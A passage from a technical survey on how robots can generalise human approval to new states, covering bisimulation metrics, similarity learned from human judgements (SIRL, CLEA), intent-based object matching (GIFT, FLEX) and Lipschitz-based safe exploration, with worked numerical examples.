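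In the first round all transport distances are zero, so only differences in reward count. An outward push loses 124 points more on the edge than on either of the other squares. The second round also considers where the pushes lead. An outward push moves the cup from the middle to the edge, and from the edge to the floor. The edge and the floor are 125 apart, because an outward push loses 125 points on the edge and none once the attempt is over. The distance between the middle and the edge therefore rises to 124 + 0.9 × 125, or 236.5.

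| Pair of squares | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 and later | Difference in best achievable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and edge | 124 | 236.5 | 236.5 | 0 |
| Inner and edge | 124 | 124.9 | 226.2 | 0 |
| Inner and middle | 0 | 111.6 | 212.9 | 0 |

The metric correctly separates the edge from its neighbour. But it also puts the inner and middle squares 213 apart, although one outward push is harmless on both. This is because a second outward push would drop the cup only from the middle square. In an open row of eight squares, the length of the cup table, even the two central squares would be 172 apart. The last column is all zeros because the robot's best option from all three squares is to keep pushing inward, which is worth −10.

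### What a small distance guarantees

Ferns and colleagues prove that the best achievable values of two states, written V*, never differ by more than the distance between them:

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

The proof computes values and distances together in rounds, starting both from zero. Suppose the inequality holds after some number of rounds, and s has a higher value than t in the next round. Let a be the best action in s. The value of t is at least the value of taking a in t, even if a is not the best action there. The values of s and t therefore differ by at most the difference in reward for a, plus γ times the difference in expected value after a.

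To bound the second part, we use the plan that moves the next-state probabilities of s onto those of t with the smallest total of probability moved times distance. Moving an amount p from u to v changes the expected value by at most p × d(u, v), because the values of u and v differ by at most d(u, v). Summed over all the moves, the change is at most the transport distance. The two parts therefore add up to at most the new d(s, t), so the inequality holds after every round and in the limit.

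The same argument works for each action separately. Le Lan and colleagues note that the optimal action values Q*(s, a) and Q*(t, a) also differ by at most d(s, t). This is the Lipschitz condition with L = 1, applied to long-term reward instead of approval.

The guarantee is strong for falls because the distance includes the difference in immediate reward. If two squares are less than 124 apart, a push that loses 1 point on one cannot drop the cup from the other. But no two neighbouring squares in the row of eight are that close, so a robot that relied on this guarantee would hardly ever extend an approval.

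The guarantee is weaker on which action is best. Each action's value can differ by at most d(s, t) between states s and t, so the best action in s is certain to be best in t if it beats every other action by more than twice that distance. In a square two pushes from the goal, a push towards the goal is worth 89 points and a push away from it about 70, so the guarantee applies only to squares at a distance of less than 9.4. But the neighbouring squares differ in value from this one by at least 9.9, and the distance cannot be smaller than the difference in value. The same is true however many pushes away the goal is, so the guarantee never establishes that the best push in one square is also the best in a neighbouring square.

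### Matching different actions

The original metric compares only actions with the same name. It therefore cannot match a push off the northern edge with a push off the eastern edge. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008), in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, removed this restriction with lax bisimulation, which starts from a distance between state-action pairs:

δ( (s, a), (t, b) ) = |R(s, a) − R(t, b)| + γ × W( P(s, a), P(t, b) )

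The two mistaken pushes both lose 125 points and end with the cup on the floor, so the distance between them is zero. To get the distance between states s and t, the method matches each action in s with the closest action in t, and each action in t with the closest action in s. The distance between the states is the largest distance between any matched pair. This distance is never larger than the original one, and the bound on optimal values still holds.

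Taylor and colleagues tested this on a cross-shaped grid with a reward at the centre and four arms of six squares each. No two of the 25 squares are bisimilar in the original sense, because the robot has to move in a different direction on each arm. With the lax metric, grouping similar squares quickly reduced the grid to six or seven groups, close to the natural arrangement of one group for the centre and one for each distance from it.

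A learner that copies values between states still has to know which action corresponds to which. Le Lan and colleagues measured how much this matters on 100 randomly generated decision processes, each with 200 states and five actions. They gave the learner the correct values for some states and had it copy the value of the nearest known state everywhere else. The lax metric did substantially better than the original one for the overall values of states. It failed to generalise the values of individual actions, since "east" in one state may correspond to "north" in its nearest neighbour. The original metric did generalise them, but Le Lan and colleagues judged it too conservative. A metric based directly on differences in optimal action values performed particularly well, but a robot that already knew those values would have solved the task and would not need human feedback.

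Approval applies to state-action pairs, but the pair distance δ can be zero between a pair the teacher would approve of and one the teacher would disapprove of. Suppose three adjacent squares lie in a row from west to east, with the goal further east. A push east from the western square and a push west from the eastern square both bring the cup to the central square and both lose 1 point, so δ between them is zero. The simulated teacher of Faulkner and colleagues would still approve of the eastward push and disapprove of the westward one, because approval also depends on what else the robot could have done from the same square. To use δ for spreading approval, a robot would have to require that the states are close as well as the pairs, which brings back much of the original strictness.

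### Learning the distance from images

An exact computation has to solve a transport problem for every pair of states and every action in each round. On the cup table, with 1,128 pairs and four pushes, this means about 4,500 problems per round. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) estimate in *MICo* that computation time in practice grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states makes it take about 32 times as long. The calculation also needs the true transition probabilities, which a robot rarely has.

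Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, instead trains a neural network to encode camera images so that distances between encodings approximate bisimulation distances. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take two recorded moments and encode both images.
2. Compute a target distance, which is the difference between the two rewards plus γ times the transport distance between the predicted next encodings.
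3. Adjust the encoder so that the distance between the two encodings moves towards the target.

The predictions are normal distributions because the transport distance between two such distributions has a simple formula. The robot uses the encodings to learn the task while the encoder is still learning.

Two images that differ only in the clouds or the time of day should then receive nearly the same encoding. In a simulated motorway drive, a car using DBC covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for a learner without this training and 107 for DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict rewards and its own next encodings. But DBC's collisions were more violent, with an average crash intensity of 2,673 against DeepMDP's 1,958. These results come from three training runs.

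DBC also makes a change that is important for feedback by comparing states only under the actions the robot's current policy takes. Taking the maximum over all actions is impractical when actions are continuous. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) had proposed this on-policy version of the metric. This version bounds the difference in value between two states as long as the robot keeps to that policy.

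The on-policy distance becomes less sensitive to a danger as the robot gets better at avoiding it. In the row of three squares, suppose the robot has learned always to push the cup inward. Every push then loses 1 point, whichever square the cup is on, so the on-policy distance between any two squares is zero. If a person had approved of an outward push from the middle, the metric would extend this approval in full to the edge, where the push drops the cup. If the robot still pushed outward once in a hundred times, the average rewards on the middle and edge squares would differ by 1.24 points instead of 124.

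MICo, short for Matching under Independent Couplings, is also on-policy. It replaces the optimal transport plan with a simpler calculation, the average distance between next states drawn independently for each of the two states. Castro and colleagues show that this reduces the computation to about the fourth power of the number of states and lets a learner estimate the distance from sampled transitions. Adding MICo improved a range of existing learners on Atari games and simulated control tasks.

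The drawback of using independent draws is that a state can have a nonzero distance from itself. If a push leaves the cup on X or Y with equal probability, two independent draws differ half the time. With X and Y 10 apart and γ at 0.9, the state's distance from itself is 4.5, whereas the transport distance would be zero. A robot that turned this distance into a kernel would give a person's approval less than full weight even in the state where the person gave it.

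### How accurate the learned distances are

Most early studies judged these methods by how much reward a learner earned, which reveals little about whether the distances are right. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, tested the encoders more directly. They compared five methods, including DBC and MICo, on 370 configurations of simulated control tasks with irrelevant noise added to the robot's observations. For each encoder they computed a denoising factor:

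(distance between random observations − distance between noisy versions of the same state) / (sum of the two distances)

A score of 1 means the encoder ignores the noise completely, and a score of 0 means two views of the same state are as far apart as two random observations.

DBC consistently performed worst, and learners without any metric did well. The table gives rewards, out of a possible 1,000, for one task in which a two-legged figure has to run. Among the metric methods, SimSR did best when the input was a list of numbers instead of images. Layer normalisation is a standard way to keep the numbers inside a network on a common scale.

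| Method | Uses a metric | Reward | Reward with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | yes | 24 | 343 |
| MICo | yes | 456 | 611 |
| SimSR | yes | 761 | 762 |
| DeepMDP | no | 348 | 776 |
| Plain learner | no | 635 | 535 |

Luo and colleagues traced much of SimSR's success to normalisation and to training the encoder to predict its own next encoding. Encoders trained on the metric alone filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their next encoding. Adding the metric to that prediction task generally brought no further improvement.

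They also list reasons why the learned distances differ from the theory. The metric describes the current policy, but the rewards in the training data come from earlier policies. The model that predicts the next encoding makes errors. Other training goals, such as earning reward, also affect the encoder.

The denoising factor measures whether an encoder treats two views of the same square alike, which would help to carry an approval from morning light to evening light. For the cup, the encoder must also separate the edge square from its neighbour, but it can score near 1 and still place these two squares very close together, as long as random pairs of observations are far apart on average.

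Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the conventional bisimulation metric defines reward differences imprecisely and so cannot represent some distinctions between states. Averaging rewards over a policy can hide such distinctions. If the robot pushes at random, squares on the eastern and western edges have the same average reward, although the cup falls from one when pushed east and from the other when pushed west. Zhang, Wang and colleagues add a measure on state-action pairs and let the weights of the reward and transition terms adapt during training. They report better results on two sets of simulated control tasks.

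### A student project on spreading advice

These studies used behavioural metrics to learn from reward, and none used the distances to generalise a person's feedback. A seminar project at the University of Hamburg in the winter of 2021–22, advised by Francisco Cruz, set out to do this for advice. The project's code repository, *Generalizing Persistent Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (GPAIRLS) by iibrahimli, replaces the K-means clusters of Broad-Persistent Advising with a bisimulation encoder. The robot learns encodings as in DBC and uses the distances between them to decide which states a piece of advice applies to.

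The change makes sense because a bisimulation encoder groups camera images by what happens next, rather than by their pixels as k-means does. But the repository's description contains no results, only the claim that the metric is "possibly providing better grouping of similar states". It includes commands for training a simulated robot and plotting its rewards, so someone could compare the two methods.

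Such a test would have to account for timing, because advice is most useful early on. At that stage, an encoder trained as in DBC has little of the robot's own behaviour to learn distances from, and that behaviour is poor. Encoder BPA avoids this problem by training its encoder in advance on a teacher's demonstrations.

### Reward in place of approval

The main objection to using these metrics for feedback is that they measure similarity by the task's reward, while a person may approve or disapprove for other reasons. Suppose the cup is sometimes full of coffee, and the reward depends only on where the cup ends up. If full and empty cups move in the same way, the two states are bisimilar and their distance is zero. Even with a perfectly accurate metric, a person's approval of a fast push with an empty cup would then extend in full to the same push with a full cup, which would spill the coffee.

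Zhang, McAllister and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in a different setting. They prove that a representation learned for one reward also serves another if the new reward depends only on factors that influence the old one. An encoder trained while a simulated figure learned to walk could therefore also support standing and running. But they point out that it would not help a robot pick up objects, because objects don't affect the reward for walking and the encoder would leave them out. The theorem partly answers the objection, because an accurate metric keeps the necessary information when a person's approval depends only on the position of the cup. Its distances may still be on the wrong scale, however, and the metric loses the necessary information when approval depends on the coffee.

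A designer could add a penalty for spills to the reward. This works for concerns the designer anticipates, but those are the ones for which the robot least needs a person watching. A more general remedy would replace the reward R in the formula with f, the probability that a careful teacher would approve. The metric would then treat two states as close if the same actions were acceptable in both and led to states for which the same was true. But to compute the distance between a familiar state and an unexplored one, the robot would already need the value of f in the unexplored state, which the metric was supposed to provide.

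The robot could fill the gap with a feedback model's predictions. The transition half of the formula, which needs no human feedback, would then add information about where each action leads. But errors in the predictions would accumulate. If every prediction is off by at most 0.05, the difference between two of them can be off by 0.1, and with γ at 0.9 the distance can be off by as much as 1, which is the whole range of f in a single step.

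### When rewards are rare

Many robots receive almost no reward signal until a task succeeds. Suppose the cup has neither fallen nor reached the goal, so every push so far has earned a reward of −1. Setting all distances to zero then satisfies the formula exactly, but this trivial metric does not distinguish the edge from any other square. To learn from reward that the edge is different, the robot has to drop the cup, which the metric was meant to prevent.

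Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, analysed this collapse in DBC, along with the opposite fault, in which encodings grow without limit. They proposed three remedies:

- a cap on the size of the encodings, which stops them from growing without limit;
- an extra reward for reaching situations that the robot's model predicted badly;
- an additional task for the encoder, which is to make it possible to work out from two successive encodings which action the robot took.

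With these changes, their method coped better with rare rewards and solved control tasks with distracting backgrounds on which earlier methods failed. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) similarly adds differences in predicted reward to keep the distances from collapsing. Both approaches help the encoder tell states apart when rewards do not. But prediction error is large wherever the robot has little experience, whether or not a person would object to what it does there.

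*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) defines similarity by what the robot can control, now and later, instead of by reward. This works fairly well for the edge of the table, since a robot can't control a cup on the floor, but the robot still needs to have seen a cup fall. It doesn't distinguish full coffee cups from empty ones if both respond to pushes in the same way.

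The falls could take place in a simulator. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the metric to states in two different decision processes, such as a simulated table and a real one, and proves that the optimal values of two such states differ by no more than the distance between the states. If the simulation is accurate, the robot can learn in it what happens at the edge and use those distances on the real table. But computing the distance between the two tables requires knowing what a push does on the real one, including at its edge.

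## Measuring similarity by human judgement

A metric based on the task's reward does not distinguish a full coffee cup from an empty one if both move in the same way, but a person sees the difference at once. Several researchers have therefore tried to learn from people which situations and behaviours are alike. This takes extra human effort, so it is worthwhile only if it makes later feedback generalise more widely.

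### Which two of three are most alike

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three trajectories at a time and asked which two were most alike. A trajectory is a sequence of states, here the path of a robot arm carrying a mug over a table. They asked for a comparison because people are better at relative judgements than at rating likeness on a scale or deciding whether two things are similar enough. The two chosen paths may look quite different. For example, someone thinking about spills and breakages might pair two paths because both stay close to the table and far from a laptop.

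SIRL, short for Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning, uses the answers to train an encoder that turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers. The distance d between two trajectories is the squared straight-line distance between their encodings. (Squaring breaks the triangle inequality, so d is a metric only in the loose sense.) Training reduces a quantity called the triplet loss:

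loss(A, P, N) = max( d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0 )

A and P are the two trajectories the person paired, N is the third, and α is a margin. The loss is zero once A is closer to P than to N by at least α. Since A and P are interchangeable, Bobu and colleagues add a second term with A and P swapped.

Suppose the encodings are A = (1, 2), P = (2, 4) and N = (3, 2), and α is 1. Then d(A, P) is 1 + 4 = 5, d(A, N) is 4 and d(P, N) is 5. The first term is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, the second is 5 − 5 + 1 = 1, and the total loss is 3. If training moves P to (1, 3), d(A, P) falls to 1, while d(A, N) stays at 4 and d(P, N) stays at 5. Both terms are then zero, so this answer has no further effect on the encoder.

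The robot then learns what a particular person wants by showing them pairs of trajectories and asking which is better. A second network assigns each encoding a reward R and is trained to fit the person's answers using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B is e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)). For example, if A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the probability is 0.73. Because the second network receives only the encoding, what it learns about one trajectory carries over to others with similar encodings. People could also compare state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories, which would extend the method to approval of single actions, but Bobu and colleagues did not test this.

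### Does it save feedback?

In the simulations, a program answered in place of a person. It computed four features of each trajectory and paired the two trajectories whose features were closest. For a seven-jointed arm, the features were the gripper's distances from the table, a laptop and a person, and how upright it held its load. The encoder received only the raw trajectory, a list of 2,037 numbers. Bobu and colleagues then created 20 preferences, each weighting the four features differently, and measured how well the robot predicted choices after 10 to 190 answers about each preference.

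The experiments compared SIRL with an encoder trained to compress and restore trajectories, encoders trained on the same number of ordinary preference answers, and an untrained encoder with random weights. After 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL predicted new preferences best, both for a robot arm and in a simpler grid task. After only 100 answers, its predictions for the arm were no better than chance unless the encoder had first learned to compress and restore trajectories. The encoders trained on preference answers often did worse than the random one, probably because they had learned patterns specific to the preferences used in training.

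SIRL therefore reduces the feedback needed for each new preference, but not necessarily the total. A single user with one fixed preference would answer 1,000 similarity questions to avoid some of the 190 preference questions. The method makes more sense when many people share an encoder, or when one person's preferences change with the situation.

A study with ten people supports sharing similarity answers across people. Each participant answered 100 similarity questions about the simulated arm and then 100 questions about an assigned preference, such as keeping the arm high above the table because there was smoke in the kitchen. An encoder trained on everyone's similarity answers recovered the relevant features twice as well as a random encoder and predicted preferences better (p = 0.025). When Bobu and colleagues trained the encoder on nine people and tested it on the tenth, it did almost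 as well (p = 0.043). However, the effect was much smaller than in simulation, and the study compared the trained encoder only with a random one. The researchers had also told participants which two features mattered, and they acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" how participants saw the task.

Participants also found it hard to choose when both features changed at once, which matters for safety. For example, one push might stop the cup a centimetre before the eastern edge, another from the same square might send it just over, and a third might move it west. Someone comparing paths would pair the first two, while someone comparing outcomes would pair the first and third. The simulated person added up the differences over all features, so a large difference in a trivial feature could outweigh a small difference that decides whether the cup falls.

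SIRL reduces this danger somewhat because it does not extend verdicts in direct proportion to distance. The triplet loss does not force paired trajectories to have the same encoding, so the reward network can still learn to score the first two pushes differently, but only if it gets feedback on pushes like the second. Without that feedback, it will probably give both a similar score.

### Learning from what people try out

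Answering questions about similarity is extra work for someone who only wants to set up a robot. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (CLEA; Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) instead infers similarity from something users already do. When people browse a menu of robot behaviours, they try out the ones that look interesting and ignore the rest. CLEA treats any two behaviours a user tried as similar, and does the same for any two the user ignored. It forms triplets from two behaviours in one group and one in the other, and trains an encoder on them with the same loss as SIRL.

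Twenty-five people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find objects in a room. They chose a video, a sound and a head movement for each of four messages, such as "searching" or "I have the item". The menus contained 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements and showed up to 100 options at a time. On average, each participant tried 73 behaviours, taking about nine seconds for each. The interface also let people choose a favourite from three options, which took 27 seconds per answer.

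A menu also produces far more triplets than a questionnaire. If a user tries three behaviours out of 100, there are 291 triplets with two tried behaviours and 13,968 with two ignored ones. Training draws on both kinds equally often. Many of these triplets must be misleading, since people can ignore two sounds for unrelated reasons, and some participants tried behaviours just to find out what the robot could do. CLEA relies on these errors averaging out over many users.

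To test the encoders, Dennler and colleagues recruited 42 other people, who each completed ten rounds of ranking five behaviours. The researchers trained a reward network on 70 per cent of each person's data and tested it on the rest. The best version combined CLEA with training to compress and restore behaviours. It predicted about 97 per cent of choices for videos and 95 per cent for sounds, significantly more than encoders trained without the exploratory data. For head movements it reached 98 per cent, but the methods did not differ significantly, and a random encoder was among the best.

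A second test used a simpler reward model, a weighted sum of the encoding's numbers, and measured how quickly its weights approached the user's. Across three types of behaviour and five encoding sizes, versions that included CLEA came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. Ten of these wins came from combining CLEA with a variational autoencoder, another network that compresses and restores behaviours. CLEA alone won only one comparison, and it scored lower than the variational autoencoder alone in nine of the 15. The data on what people explored was therefore most useful when added to other training.

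The encodings picked up meaning that appearance alone does not show. For an image of a map that a user had chosen for "searching", the nearest images under CLEA were map-like, while those under encoders trained only to reconstruct images were other square compositions. Dennler and colleagues also point out that gestures of fear and excitement involve very similar joint movements, although people interpret them quite differently.

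CLEA assumes that every behaviour users can choose from works without errors, so they choose only by personal preference. This assumption suits a robot's signals but not pushing a cup near an edge, where exploring an option would mean carrying it out. Trying a behaviour also doesn't imply approving of it, since someone might try a push because it looks alarming.

Both SIRL and CLEA need a separate reward model to turn encodings into preferences. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, use similarity itself as the reward. They train an encoder to separate trajectories that people preferred from those they rejected, then encode the whole preferred set as a single vector. At each step, the robot's reward is the cosine similarity between its trajectory so far and that vector. A robot can also avoid what resembles images of failure. Because the encoder learns from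 sets of trajectories instead of individual comparisons, a few wrong labels matter less. Results on simulated control tasks stayed stable with up to 20 per cent of labels wrong, while competing methods lost as much as 73 per cent of their performance on some datasets. With 40 per cent wrong, every method got worse.

### Likeness depends on the purpose

Research on images has used similar questions on a much larger scale. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) adjusted vision networks to match people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures. Before the adjustment, one network placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. The adjusted networks were also better at recognising categories from a single labelled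 example in 32 of 40 tests. This is encouraging for robots, because recognising a category from one example is much like generalising from one approval.

However, people often disagree about what is similar. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, people agreed only 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choices. An encoder trained on everyone's answers learns an average that may not suit the person giving the robot feedback.

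Some of the disagreement arises because the question doesn't say what the comparison is for. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) gives the example of pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart picture can be grouped with the canoe because both show vehicles, or with the dog because both contain an animal. People who saw these pictures alongside a reference picture of a deer picked the canoe as the odd one out, while a model without this context picked the dog.

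Born and colleagues let the context change how much each part of an encoding counts. In a simplified version with one number for "animal" and one for "vehicle", the dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the cart (0.7, 0.7). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives the cart a similarity of 0.7 to both the dog and the canoe. If using a deer as the context multiplies the animal number by 1.5 and the vehicle number by 0.5, the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 1.05 and its similarity to the canoe falls to 0.35. Their learned version of this adjustment predicted people's choices up to 15 per cent better than a model without context.

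A robot has the same problem whenever a person approves of something without explaining why. An encoder with one fixed distance uses the same notion of similarity for every purpose.

### Inferring the purpose from demonstrations

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) makes similarity depend on what the person is trying to achieve. In its example, someone shows a robot how to pack a bag for an art class by putting in a paintbrush. Later the robot has to pack again, but the paintbrush is gone and there are new objects on the table. The best match for the paintbrush depends on how the robot compares the objects.

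| Kind of similarity | What the robot compares | Match for the paintbrush |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | how the objects look | dish scrubber |
| Verbal | how people name or describe them | toothbrush |
| Intent-based | their role in "pack art supplies" | molding clay |

Only the clay belongs in the bag. If the person instead wanted to set aside painting supplies, watercolours and an easel would match the paintbrush, but the clay would not.

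GIFT stands for Generalizing Intent for Flexible Test-Time rewards. It begins with a reward that the robot has learned from demonstrations, and leaves that reward unchanged. A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, does the rest in three calls:

1. The model compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary trajectories in the same scenes, such as the shortest path, and suggests what the person wants. It receives the trajectories as named measurements over time.
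2. It groups the objects in the demonstrations by what they have in common for this purpose, and expresses each common property as a question, such as "is this a fruit?".
3. It matches each new object with a familiar one that plays the same role, or labels it a "distractor" if none does.

The instructions for the first call include an example with a banana and a scalpel. On the ordinary path, their closeness rises from 0.11 to 0.85, while on the person's path it falls from 0.45 to 0.14. A suitable conclusion is that the person wants to keep food away from sharp tools. The instructions require categories instead of particular objects because "keep bananas away from scalpels" would not help the robot handle a peach and a knife.

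The robot then scores a new trajectory as though each new object were its familiar match, leaving all positions and movements unchanged. Suppose the learned reward gives 3 points for a paintbrush in the bag and none for a distractor. With the intent "pack art supplies", the clay matches the paintbrush and earns 3 points, while the toothbrush matches a distractor and earns none. Matching objects by name would reverse these scores.

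In kernel notation, K(s, s′ | ω) is the similarity between a familiar state s and a new state s′ given the intent ω. The robot replaces s′ with the familiar state that has the highest K. Amin and colleagues allow K to be any number from 0 to 1, but the version they built uses only 1 for a match and 0 for a distractor.

### Four tasks and a real arm

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on a simulated seven-jointed arm with four tasks. The robot had to carry a mug without bringing liquid near objects that water could damage, and sweep paper items away from a spill. The other two tasks had two possible intents each: packing a backpack with either art supplies or reading material, and storing either valuables or electronics in a drawer. The abstract mentions over 50 unseen objects, but the description of the experiment gives this as the total for training and testing combined.

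GIFT was compared with three other ways of matching objects. One compared encodings of pictures, another compared encodings of written descriptions, and the third used the same language model as GIFT but without the intent in its input. Each method was scored on how often the resulting reward correctly predicted which of two new trajectories the person would prefer, with half a point for a tie. GIFT scored highest on all four tasks, beating the next best method by about 20 per cent on the backpack and drawer tasks and about 7 per cent on the mug and spill tasks. The larger gains came where the same objects could serve several purposes, as one would expect if including the intent is what helps.

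The researchers also examined the individual matches. A false positive is an irrelevant object matched with a familiar one, such as a toothbrush treated as a paintbrush. A false negative is a relevant object labelled a distractor, such as the clay. For the backpack and the drawer, they deliberately included confusing objects. Some had similar names, some looked similar (a broomstick and the paintbrush), and some could be grouped in more than one way. For example, a metal paintbrush could be grouped with a screwdriver because both are metal, or with a wooden pencil because both are art supplies. On these objects, GIFT made fewer errors of both kinds than the picture and description methods. The language model without the intent missed many relevant objects.

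The picture and description methods did badly even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best threshold for a match. Suppose the clay is the right match for the paintbrush but has a similarity of only 0.3, while a toothbrush has 0.8 and a broomstick 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 accepts the two wrong objects and rejects the clay. Lowering it to 0.2 accepts all three, and raising it to 0.9 rejects all three. No threshold accepts only the clay, because both wrong objects rank above it. Similarly, if a robot using these similarities narrows its kernel to extend approvals more cautiously, it will lose the good matches before the bad ones.

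Amin and colleagues recreated two of the tasks on a real Franka arm and inferred the intents from demonstrations on that robot. They scored sets of four movements, each handling a different new object, and converted the scores into probabilities. GIFT gave higher probabilities to packing the molding clay and storing an iPhone, and treated the confusing objects as distractors. This is good evidence that the method works with real demonstrations, but the robot only had to choose among four feasible movements.

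The evidence for the inferred intents is weaker. Amin and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each inferred intent and the true one, and found that the inferred intents were closer to the true ones than a generic statement such as "the human prefers to move objects" was. If they compared encodings of the two sentences, they measured similarity of wording, and "store valuables" and "store vegetables" might also score as similar. The success of the matching is better evidence that the intents were adequate.

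### What the error bound covers

Replacing new objects with familiar ones could distort the reward, so Amin and colleagues give a bound on the error. They assume a Lipschitz condition with 1 − K as the distance, so that the learned reward R changes by at most L × (1 − K) between two states. For a new trajectory ξ′ with states s′, let f(s′) be the familiar state that replaces s′, and let R̃(ξ′) be the reward after all the replacements. Adding up the largest possible change at each step gives

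|R̃(ξ′) − R(ξ′)| ≤ L × Σ ( 1 − K(f(s′), s′ | ω) )

If L is 10 and a trajectory has 20 steps, each with a similarity of 0.95, the total error is at most 10 × 20 × 0.05, or 10. Whether this is small depends on how much the rewards of good and bad trajectories differ.

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is only a rough guide with their two-valued kernel. For a match, 1 − K is 0, so the condition requires the learned reward to give the clay exactly the same score as the paintbrush without any replacement, which would make GIFT unnecessary. For a distractor, 1 − K is 1, so the bound allows an error of L at every step. A graded kernel, perhaps based on the language model's confidence, would make the condition more plausible.

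A graded kernel would not remove another limitation, which is that the bound compares two versions of the learned reward. R(ξ′) is the score the robot would get by applying that reward directly to the new objects, and Amin and colleagues themselves warn that such scores can be arbitrary. What matters is the reward the person has in mind, R*. Suppose the learned reward differs from R* by at most ε on familiar states, and R* meets the Lipschitz condition. Then the error per step is at most

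ε + L × ( 1 − K )

This guarantee would be useful, but it holds only if K reflects the person's real purpose. If the language model infers the wrong purpose, it can assign a similarity of 1 to two objects that the person would treat quite differently.

### When the intent is wrong or incomplete

Amin and colleagues identify the level of abstraction as a weakness, because the language model may describe the same demonstration narrowly or broadly, which changes the matches. The rule "keep coffee away from laptops" doesn't cover a phone, "keep liquids away from electronics" does, and "keep things away from valuable objects" may stop the robot from putting a napkin next to a vase. A few demonstrations can fit all three rules. A stronger model than GPT-4o would probably make fewer avoidable mistakes, but it could not recover a distinction that the demonstrations don't contain.

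GIFT also does not measure its confidence in a match or abstain when confidence is low. It runs the matching ten times and keeps the most common answer, so low agreement between runs could serve as a rough warning sign. But it infers the intent only once for all ten runs, and if that intent is wrong, the runs may agree on the wrong match.

If the model does not abstain, an object it fails to recognise as relevant becomes a distractor, which the robot treats as irrelevant. This is fairly harmless when the robot is packing a bag, because the object stays on the table, but it is dangerous when the robot is carrying coffee. If the model labels a hearing aid a distractor, the robot may carry the full mug directly over it. A safer default for that task would be to treat unfamiliar objects as sensitive to water until someone says otherwise.

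Even a correct intent covers only part of what a person cares about. A glass jar of ink is as much an art supply as a paintbrush, so GIFT should match the two. But a robot that learned to drop paintbrushes into the bag from 20 centimetres would also drop the jar, because GIFT keeps the movement and changes only the object's identity. A person's approval of packing the paintbrush could reasonably extend to packing the ink, but their approval of how the robot packed the paintbrush could not.

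Language models can also judge meaning by similarity of wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports an experiment in which small changes of wording reversed the meaning of moral scenarios. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two campaigns about the same. This is the same kind of mistake as matching a paintbrush with a toothbrush, though the four models tested are now old.

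A person can also correct the robot's representation of the task directly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which builds on GIFT, describes FLEX, a system that turns spoken or written corrections into changes to the features in the robot's reward. If a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds a feature for distance to the laptop, broadens it to cover all electronics, and removes a feature about a wooden bowl that no longer seems relevant. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much each remaining feature matters.

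In a grid task where the only fault was an overly narrow feature, FLEX scored 0.91 on a scale from the worst possible trajectory (0) to the best (1). Letting the language model rewrite the features in one step scored 0.72, and methods that could only add or only remove features scored 0.59 and 0.70. In a study, 12 people corrected a simulated arm in their own words and rated FLEX significantly higher for understanding their intent than the methods that only added or only removed features.

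FLEX still depends on the language model's common sense to decide how far to widen a correction and what to remove. According to the paper, this works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. The study didn't test such preferences because it assigned participants conventional ones, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from paper, and a bowling ball away from glass. If a user cares about the wooden bowl for a reason the model can't infer, the model may remove the bowl from the reward, and the robot will ignore it until the user complains.

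## When similarity can certify an untried action as safe

A robot that mishandles a wooden bowl can learn from the user's complaint, but a complaint comes too late for a cup that has already fallen. Research on safe exploration therefore uses similarity more strictly, letting a robot try a new action only if it can work out beforehand, from actions it has already measured, that the result will be acceptable. Under the right assumptions this guarantees safety, and it is the best argument that a robot can generalise safely to actions nobody has judged.

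### From a safety score to a safe distance

Suppose every push has a safety score f that must not fall below a limit h. If the score satisfies the Lipschitz condition and the robot knows it for one push x, then for any other push x′ at distance d,

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L × d

The new push is safe whenever the right-hand side is at least h, which is the case for every push within a distance of (f(x) − h) / L. With a score of 0.6, an L of 2 per metre and a limit of 0, the robot can certify everything within 0.3 metres. At 0.2 metres the score is at least 0.2. At 0.4 metres it could be as low as −0.2, so the robot has to leave that push alone, although it may be harmless. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1, the robot subtracts this from the score first, and the radius shrinks to 0.25 metres. (GIFT's error bound uses the same inequality, but for errors in reward.)

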